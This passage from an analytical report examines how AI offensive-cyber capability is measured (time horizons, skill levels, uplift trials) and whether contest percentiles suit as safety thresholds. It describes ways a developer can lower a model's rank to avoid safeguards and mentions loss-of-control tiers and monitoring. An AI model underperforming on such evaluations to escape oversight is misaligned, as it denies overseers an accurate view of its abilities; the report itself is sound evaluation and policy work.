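First solve time is easy to collect because many scoreboards record it, and weaker teams don't affect it. It also gives a simple definition of an expert, which is the fastest team. But the fastest team can differ from puzzle to puzzle, and the first solve time depends on which teams compete. If the fastest team solves a puzzle in 12 minutes and the median team takes 90, the puzzle counts as a 12-minute task. If the fastest team hadn't competed, it might have counted as a 25-minute task.

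First solve time can also overstate difficulty. If the clock starts when the contest opens and every strong team leaves an easy puzzle until the second day, its first solve time will be more than 24 hours.

AI use by contestants is now a bigger problem. Solve times at picoCTF have fallen, probably because contestants used AI. That fall would cut the horizon of an agent that solves half of the hard challenges from roughly 40 minutes to 5, even if the agent stayed the same.

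### Six minutes or an hour?

Published cyber time horizons vary widely, even for AI systems from about the same time. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) looks back on a June 2025 estimate that put the best models' 50% horizon at only 6 minutes, a tenth of Palisade's March figure. That estimate came from the post *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, which combined four existing sets of tasks with a new one to cover a wide range of human solve times.

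AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the horizon at over an hour by mid-2025. More recent estimates come from AISI and the company Lyptus Research, whose study of 291 tasks involved ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises the Lyptus results.

| Estimate by | AI systems | Success rate | Time horizon |
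|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov | Agents at a March 2025 contest | 50% | About 1 hour |
| Peters | Best models of June 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| AISI | Best models of mid-2025 | 50% | Over 1 hour |
| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| Lyptus Research | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, 2 million tokens | 50% | About 3 hours |
| Lyptus Research | GPT-5.3 Codex, 10 million tokens | 50% | 10.5 hours |

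Some of the gap between 6 minutes and an hour probably comes from the number of attempts. Peters gave each model one try at a task, whereas the teams at Cyber Apocalypse had days to get the best out of their agents. The tasks and the human times also differed.

Peters's 6 minutes in June 2025 and Lyptus's 3 hours for models released early in 2026 shouldn't be joined into one trend, because that would imply about five doublings in eight months, or one every seven weeks. Both studies found much slower growth. Peters found a doubling time of about 5 months, and Lyptus found 5.7 months for the period since 2024.

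The doubling times agree much better than the horizons do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months for AISI's own tasks, though the estimate three months earlier was 8 months. Better agreement is to be expected, because researchers who disagree about who is an expert can still agree that a horizon has doubled. Suppose that median players take four times as long as top players on every task. An AI's horizon might then grow from one hour to two by the top players' times, which would be from four hours to eight by the median players' times.

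Changing the reference population can distort both the level and the growth of an AI's percentile. With solve times, it changes only the level, provided the slower group is slower by the same factor on every task. But median players may take twice as long on easy puzzles and never finish the hard ones, in which case the choice of reference group affects the trend too.

The AI's token budget also affects its horizon. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million tokens to 10 million, the model's horizon grew from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At Lyptus's doubling time, a gain that large would take ten months of progress.

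### When the tasks run out

Estimating an AI's time horizon requires tasks that it fails. If it succeeds at nearly everything, the results don't show where its success rate drops to 50%. In the invented example above, an agent with a horizon of 400 hours would solve 99.4% of 12-hour tasks and one with a horizon of 4,000 hours would solve 99.98%, a difference too small to detect with any realistic number of such tasks.

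The longest task in AISI's set of separate hacking tasks takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit partly because, without it, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do with a larger token budget.

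The data on human solve times is also weakest for the longest tasks. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the longest six, each of which takes an expert more than a working day.

METR has the same problem with software. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also matter more at the top of the range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but had less effect on earlier models.

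A stricter success rate would bring the horizon back within the range of task lengths, and would be more relevant to anyone who needs an AI to work every time. But measuring it requires far more tasks, and the tasks must be nearly flawless. METR (2026) calculates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

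Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. METR's tasks are self-contained, but months-long jobs usually require people to work with others. An AI with a horizon of several months on these tasks might still fail at a months-long intrusion that depends on dealing with accomplices or reacting to defenders.

Even within the range of the tasks, human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task will be for an AI. AISI acknowledges that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, and that it easily completes others that people find hard. A time horizon therefore hides uneven skills, much as a percentile does.

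### Apprentice to expert

AISI also sorts its tasks into four levels according to the skill and experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026, gives the number of tasks at each level in the 70-task version that it uses for comparisons over time:

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
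| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, and by late 2025 they completed 50% on average. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

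These results don't depend on who registered for a contest, how hard they tried, or whether they used AI. Every model also gets the same tasks, which makes the levels useful for comparing models. AISI found, for instance, that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, performed about as well at all four levels as the best closed models released four months earlier.

The skill levels describe the tasks, not the AI. To interpret Mythos Preview's 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, a reader would need to know how often real experts solve the same tasks. The model is well behind them if they solve 95%, but well ahead if they solve 50% because each expert knows only some of the subjects. The 73% figure alone doesn't mean that the model is better than 73% of experts, or that it has the abilities of someone with ten years' experience.

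Years of experience are also an imperfect measure of skill. The ten professionals in the Stanford study got very different scores on the same network. Someone who has written security policies for ten years may be worse at breaking into a server than a student who competes in hacking contests every weekend.

In its accounts of its results, AISI explains what the levels mean, but not who assigns tasks to them or whether it checks the assignments by giving the tasks to people with different amounts of experience. Its definition of apprentice level also changed, from less than one year of experience in the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* to one to three years in the mid-2026 post. The difference may only be loose wording, but readers could interpret the same result on "apprentice-level" tasks quite differently depending on which definition they use.

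Skill levels also share some practical problems with percentiles. The 70-task version has only eight expert-level tasks, so each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the expert-level success rate. Scores still depend on the harness, meaning the tools and instructions around the model. AISI improved one model's harness and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The levels also have a ceiling, because no task in the set is harder than "expert". AISI has since turned to cyber ranges for its hardest tests.

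### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the difference in performance between people who have an AI and similar people who don't. If 30% of the group with AI complete a task and 20% of the group without it do, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Researchers can assign people to the groups at random and control who uses AI, which isn't possible in open contests.

AISI commissioned RAND to run such a trial, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in May. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges on networks, operating systems and vulnerable software, arranged into three attack chains. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

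| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in completing the easiest attack chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who finished a challenge, with AI compared with without | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, and Aguirre and colleagues generally found no statistically significant uplift from AI in completing a whole attack. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. The researchers think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally at every step. The models also refused some requests from half of the people with AI access, which slowed them down.

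The trial was too small to tell a moderate benefit from none, at least for novices, so the lack of statistical significance doesn't show that the AI was useless. If half the participants were novices, the trial compared only about 40 novices with AI and 40 without. With success rates near 50%, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 18 percentage points about one time in ten.

Its models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. In the second RAND study, published a month later, Claude Code solved all the same challenges with instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve challenges that both novices and technical users had failed to solve with the chatbots of August 2025.

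That conclusion is convincing but indirect, because no novices took part in the second study. RAND's researchers ran the agent, and an untrained person might have given up when the agent got stuck or failed to notice that anything was wrong. The models were also newer and worked as an agent instead of a chatbot, so the two studies can't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

RAND also saw one model build on progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. That run was presumably easier than starting from scratch, as the human participants had to. But this hardly changes the overall comparison, because so few people had completed the harder chains at all.

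If an agent can do the whole job, uplift can be estimated by subtracting the person's own success rate from the agent's. In a hypothetical example, an agent solves 60% of a set of tasks, novices solve 5% and experts solve 70%. A novice who hands everything to the agent gains 55 percentage points, while an expert who does the same loses 10. The agent would have a low percentile rank among experts, yet it would turn many novices into fairly capable attackers.

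People who work with an AI are harder to predict. In the university contest that Tang and colleagues studied, experienced players gave the AI more technical detail and got better results, while many weaker players repeated vague requests, hoping for a correct answer. An expert may therefore gain more than a novice on a hard task that the AI can't finish alone, even if the novice gains more on an easy one.

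An AI's uplift therefore always depends on who is using it. RAND studied people below the level of expert hackers to find out whether AI could create new attackers. Its results can't show how much AI helps a skilled criminal group. A trial with experts would run into the same problem as every other measure, which is deciding who counts as an expert.

AI can also help defenders. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave this out, and they recommend including active defenders in future tests. The result would then depend on the defenders' skill too, so researchers would have to choose two groups of people instead of one.

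## Can a percentile serve as a threshold for dangerous capability?

A percentile can indicate that an AI needs closer testing, but it makes a poor capability threshold (a defined level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards). The main cyber thresholds in company policies and laws refer to tasks, uplift or harm, not percentiles.

### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. It requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

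OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, and either is enough. The first is that the model can, without human help, find and write working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems in real use. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one its owner has strengthened against attack.

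OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, has three cyber tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give help "equivalent to publicly available resources", or materially assist attacks that use known methods | Uplift |
| 2 | Give small organisations substantial uplift by "removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Uplift and scale |
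| 3 | Meet either condition for Critical | Defined tasks |

These tiers mention people only as users and supervisors, and don't compare their abilities with the AI's. The same document does make that comparison, though without percentiles, in its tiers for loss of control, the risk that humans can no longer direct a model or shut it down. A tier 2 model is "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on complex, sustained tasks, and a tier 3 model is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects.

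OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model was Critical. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

The automated tests shared some of the limits of contests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits.

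Experts led some of the tests, so human expertise was part of the evidence. But OpenAI reported no human results on the same targets, and its definition didn't require any.

The definition still left a lot to judgement. A browser and an operating system are certainly critical software, but it's debatable whether two kinds of target amount to "many" systems. OpenAI was probably being cautious, since its policy is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out.

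Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists cyberattacks among the misuse risks, alongside harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the cyber level if it gave attackers enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale. This definition does not rank the model against humans. In April 2026, the company added a second kind of threshold, called a Tracked Capability Level, according to a later update to its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). One of these covers stealth and situational awareness, which contests seldom measure.

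Anthropic has been more reluctant to set a cyber threshold. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* named cyber operations as an area that needed investigation but set no formal threshold for it. Anthropic has since reorganised the policy. The main text of version 3.4 (2026) consists of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and rules for published risk reports, and the notes on Anthropic's earlier system of safety levels are in an appendix.

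### The laws

The research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company policy frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk by the harm that might result. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident to which a model materially contributes. A cyberattack can count if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight.

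The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, treats cyber offence as one of four main risks. OpenAI's framework describes the same risk in terms of both uplift and harm, as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for instance by making it much easier for new attackers to get started.

Both laws set their thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, not by hacking ability. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. Training computation is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, and unlike a percentile, it doesn't depend on who entered a contest.

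The harm thresholds are much closer to what the public cares about, but nobody can test directly whether a model will cause $1 billion in damage. A developer has to work out which attacks could cause that much damage, which abilities those attacks need and which tasks would reveal those abilities. A percentile would have to help with one of these steps.

### The case for percentiles

A legislator can understand "better than nine in ten human teams" far more easily than a phrase about exploits of all severity levels, which helps when politicians have to debate a rule and voters have to accept it.

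Percentiles are also cheap and quick to obtain. The Stanford study paid its ten professionals $20,000, and RAND's uplift trial took about four months to run and a few more to report. A large contest lets researchers compare an AI with thousands of human teams in a few days, without paying the teams, who enter for their own reasons.

Percentiles also have the advantage of independence, because anyone with a scoreboard can calculate an AI's rank in an open contest. In 2025 Palisade Research ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 without needing the company's permission. By contrast, OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, helped to design the tests, judged the results and decided to release the model. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that Google DeepMind's policy also relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

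Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges have already given useful early warning. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' success rate on these challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. In response, the company planned as though each new model could reach High. It released the first model that it treated as High about three months later, in February 2026.

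Those figures are shares of challenges solved, not ranks. But a rank could have served as a warning at least as early, since GPT-5, the model that solved 27%, finished ahead of 93% of the active teams in the 2025 ASIS qualifier.

### A "top 10%" rule

Suppose that a regulator required stronger safeguards for any AI that finished in the top 10% of a hacking contest. CAI, the best agent in AI vs. Humans, came 20th. Whether it crossed the line depends on which teams the regulator counts:

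| Teams counted | Number of teams | Lowest place in the top 10% | CAI's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 403 | 40th | Top 5.0%, over the line |
| Active | 158 | 15th | Top 12.7%, under the line |

The choice would matter for the other agents too. Five of the agents in Palisade's results finished in the top 40 and none finished in the top 15, so the regulator would have classified either five agents as dangerous or none, depending on the cutoff.

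A regulator could solve that problem by writing "active teams" into the rule, but the result would still depend on the contest. CAI missed the top 10% of registered teams by 47 places in its next contest, Cyber Apocalypse. If one contest were enough to trigger the rule, Claude would have needed stronger safeguards in 2025 because it did well against high-school students at picoCTF.

A regulator could tie the threshold to a particular contest, but contests can close, and their fields change from year to year. As human teams adopt AI, an agent could drop back below the threshold while remaining just as able to break into a network, which a safety threshold should not allow.

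Written thresholds aren't fixed either. By July 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy in under three years, going by the list on its website and the later version 3.4. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, eleven days after announcing that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported this as a rewrite of the company's main security document. A company invites suspicion when it changes its rules just as a model reaches them, though the old rules may well have been out of date.

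The meaning of a tier can also change without anyone rewriting its definition. OpenAI's lowest cyber tier includes help equivalent to publicly available resources. As free models improve, so do those resources, and a model could move to a lower tier without becoming any less useful to an attacker. OpenAI avoided this problem in its tier for biological and chemical weapons by measuring assistance to novices relative to the tools available in 2021, and it could do the same for hacking.

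Anyone can see when a company rewrites a policy, and a regulator can object, but a percentile can change simply because a few hundred people choose to enter a competition or skip it.

### Skill is only part of the harm

A threshold should depend on how much damage an AI could do, and a percentile reflects only part of that. Lin and colleagues, who tested the ARTEMIS agent on Stanford's network, argue that contests miss the risk from an AI's speed and from running many copies at once. A contest counts each flag once, and an agent that solves ten puzzles in an hour still ranks below a team that solves eleven in two days.

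Availability also matters. In an invented example, the developer of an elite agent restricts it to 1,000 vetted users, one of whom is an attacker. A mediocre agent is free to download, and 1,000 of its users are attackers. Each attacker tries 100 companies. The elite agent succeeds half the time and the mediocre one 2% of the time, which makes 50 break-ins with the elite agent and 2,000 with the mediocre one.

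| Agent | Attackers | Attempts | Success rate | Companies breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite, restricted | 1 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Mediocre, free | 1,000 | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 |

A "top 10%" rule would probably flag the elite agent and miss the mediocre one, although the mediocre one does 40 times as much damage by this count. But the count leaves out how severe each break-in is. One at a power company might do more harm than 2,000 at small shops, and only the elite agent may be capable of it. A set of thresholds therefore has to cover both large numbers of minor break-ins and single severe ones.

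A written definition can distinguish between kinds of attack. OpenAI's second tier covers small organisations and the removal of bottlenecks to attacks at scale, while its third covers well-defended targets. OpenAI's policy proposal *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes the same distinction, arguing that AI is changing the "speed, scale, and economics" of cybersecurity and that defenders need help before offensive abilities become widely available.

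Still, a threshold based only on a model's ability can't reflect how available the model is, because the developer decides who gets it. OpenAI considers its release and distribution strategy when it chooses safeguards. It at first limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can't restrict access later, which is a good reason to set a lower threshold for those models.

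### Too little room at the top

OpenAI did not treat GPT-5 as High, but the model was ahead of 93% of the active teams at ASIS. That left seven percentile points for all more capable models, including those rated High and Critical. OpenAI rated the later GPT-5.6 Sol as High and Astra as Critical, a difference large enough to change how the company trained and released its models. In a contest like ASIS, both might have finished above nearly everyone, with their order depending on one puzzle or a tie-break.

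A regulator could switch to harder contests, in which the best models still fail, but the human competitors would also be stronger, so the same percentile would represent a different level of skill. Models can also exhaust a set of defined tasks, as they did with ExploitBench, but evaluators can add harder tasks without having to find stronger competitors.

### Gaming the rank and measuring it in time

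If a high rank triggers costly safeguards, a developer has a reason to want a low one, even though a high rank would help it advertise a hacking tool. A low rank is also much easier to get. The developer could enter its agent late, give it a poor harness or a small budget, or choose a contest full of strong teams, like the Codegate final. None of these choices requires cheating, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the developer made any of them to lower the rank.

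Defined tests have the same weakness if the developer runs them, since a bad harness lowers every kind of score. OpenAI partly deals with this by treating the result of any one elicitation attempt as a minimum for what the model can do. Outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute are a better safeguard because they can choose their own harness and budget, whereas a contest organiser can't control how hard an entrant tries.

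Timing is a bigger obstacle, because Palisade ranked GPT-5 after OpenAI had released it, when a threshold could no longer have delayed the release. OpenAI first warned about Astra almost four weeks before the model was released on 3 September. Even that was late under OpenAI's own framework, which requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, and the company had to pause internal work that didn't meet its new security requirements.

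A developer could enter an unreleased model in a live contest, but it would have to wait for a suitable one and connect a possibly dangerous model to somebody else's computers. After the accidental break-ins of the summer of 2026, that looks unwise. A private contest with recruited players would be safer, but it would lose most of the cost advantage of using an existing contest.

### Limits relative to people

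OpenAI has also proposed a much broader threshold, for AI ability in general. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two principles behind the proposal. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but they don't say where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

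Like a percentile, a limit set relative to people moves as their abilities change, but here it does so deliberately. If engineers with better tools can supervise a stronger AI, it makes sense for the limit to rise with them. The same reasoning could apply to hacking, because an attack does less damage when defenders are better. But the relevant people would then be the defenders of hospitals and power grids, many of whom may improve much more slowly than the top CTF teams.

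The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it as a metric for the whole industry a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. The model reads a text and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next piece. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n pieces that actually came next, then

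Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity = e^loss

In a made-up text of three pieces, a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen at random among four equally likely pieces each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but the comparison is misleading in one respect, because an IQ score places someone within a human population and perplexity doesn't. For years, language models have predicted the next piece of text better than people do, so a human percentile on that task would be useless. Someone would still have to decide what perplexity means a model is more capable than people by a given amount.

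Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own record of loss over time and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

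The second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. Loss is measured before that stage, so it doesn't depend on it. For example, a shared limit might forbid any perplexity below 4. A developer could stop pretraining at 4.1 and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning with coding and security tasks. Its models could then become much better at hacking every few months without getting any closer to the limit.

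This objection seems decisive against using perplexity as a threshold for hacking. It is weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which suggested limits based on loss "and other measurements" and aimed at control of AI in general, not at preventing cyberattacks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for one such metric. He also quotes a member of METR who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power alone, since developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing.

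Perplexity can keep improving after a model reaches the top percentile, and it can be measured earlier, before the model has learned to use tools. It could also keep a fixed meaning if every developer used the same secret text and the same way of counting. But its link to cyber harm is even weaker than a percentile's, because a model that comes 20th in a hacking contest has at least done some hacking.

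### Let the rank raise the alarm

A percentile is best used as a trigger for further tests. If a model ranked high, the developer would have to test it on defined tasks, and the results would determine whether it needed stronger safeguards. Evaluators would choose the tasks based on a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they would attack and what currently stops them.

A trigger can be much cruder than a threshold, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. Suppose a regulator watches 20 models, four of which are dangerous. A trigger at the top 25% of teams sends all four dangerous models for testing, along with six safe ones. A trigger at the top 5% sends only two of the dangerous models and one safe one. The first is clearly better unless the tests are extremely expensive. With a loose trigger, it also matters less which teams the regulator counts. In AI vs.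 Humans, CAI would have set off the 25% trigger on either count.

The regulator must not treat a low contest rank as ruling out dangerous capability. OpenAI says some of its automated evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, although a high score doesn't prove that it has. A contest rank can't help rule this out, because a low rank may come from a bad harness or an unusually strong field, and a mid-ranked agent may still be dangerous in large numbers.

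OpenAI's handling of Astra followed roughly this pattern, with internal evaluations in place of a contest rank. The company tightened security as soon as it saw strong early results, then tested the model more thoroughly to determine whether it was Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the resulting measures, including stricter isolation of the model during development and monitoring of its use. Crossing the Critical threshold delayed the release and changed its terms, but didn't prevent it.

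Whether the safeguards are adequate therefore matters as much as where the threshold is set. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether 91.5% is enough depends on how many people try, how often they can try again and what the remaining answers let them do. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses which safeguards are sufficient, a question that ranking the model against humans cannot answer.

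Even as a trigger, a percentile is now nearly redundant for the strongest models, because they can all be expected to reach it. OpenAI already assumed in 2025 that each new model might be High, and if a current model failed to reach the top 25% of an ordinary contest, that would mainly be a reason to doubt its harness.

Percentiles could be more useful for cheap models and models that anyone can download, especially when the developer publishes no cyber tests. An outside group could enter such a model in a contest within days of its release and report a high result to a government tester. The report would come too late to stop the release, but it could give defenders some warning.
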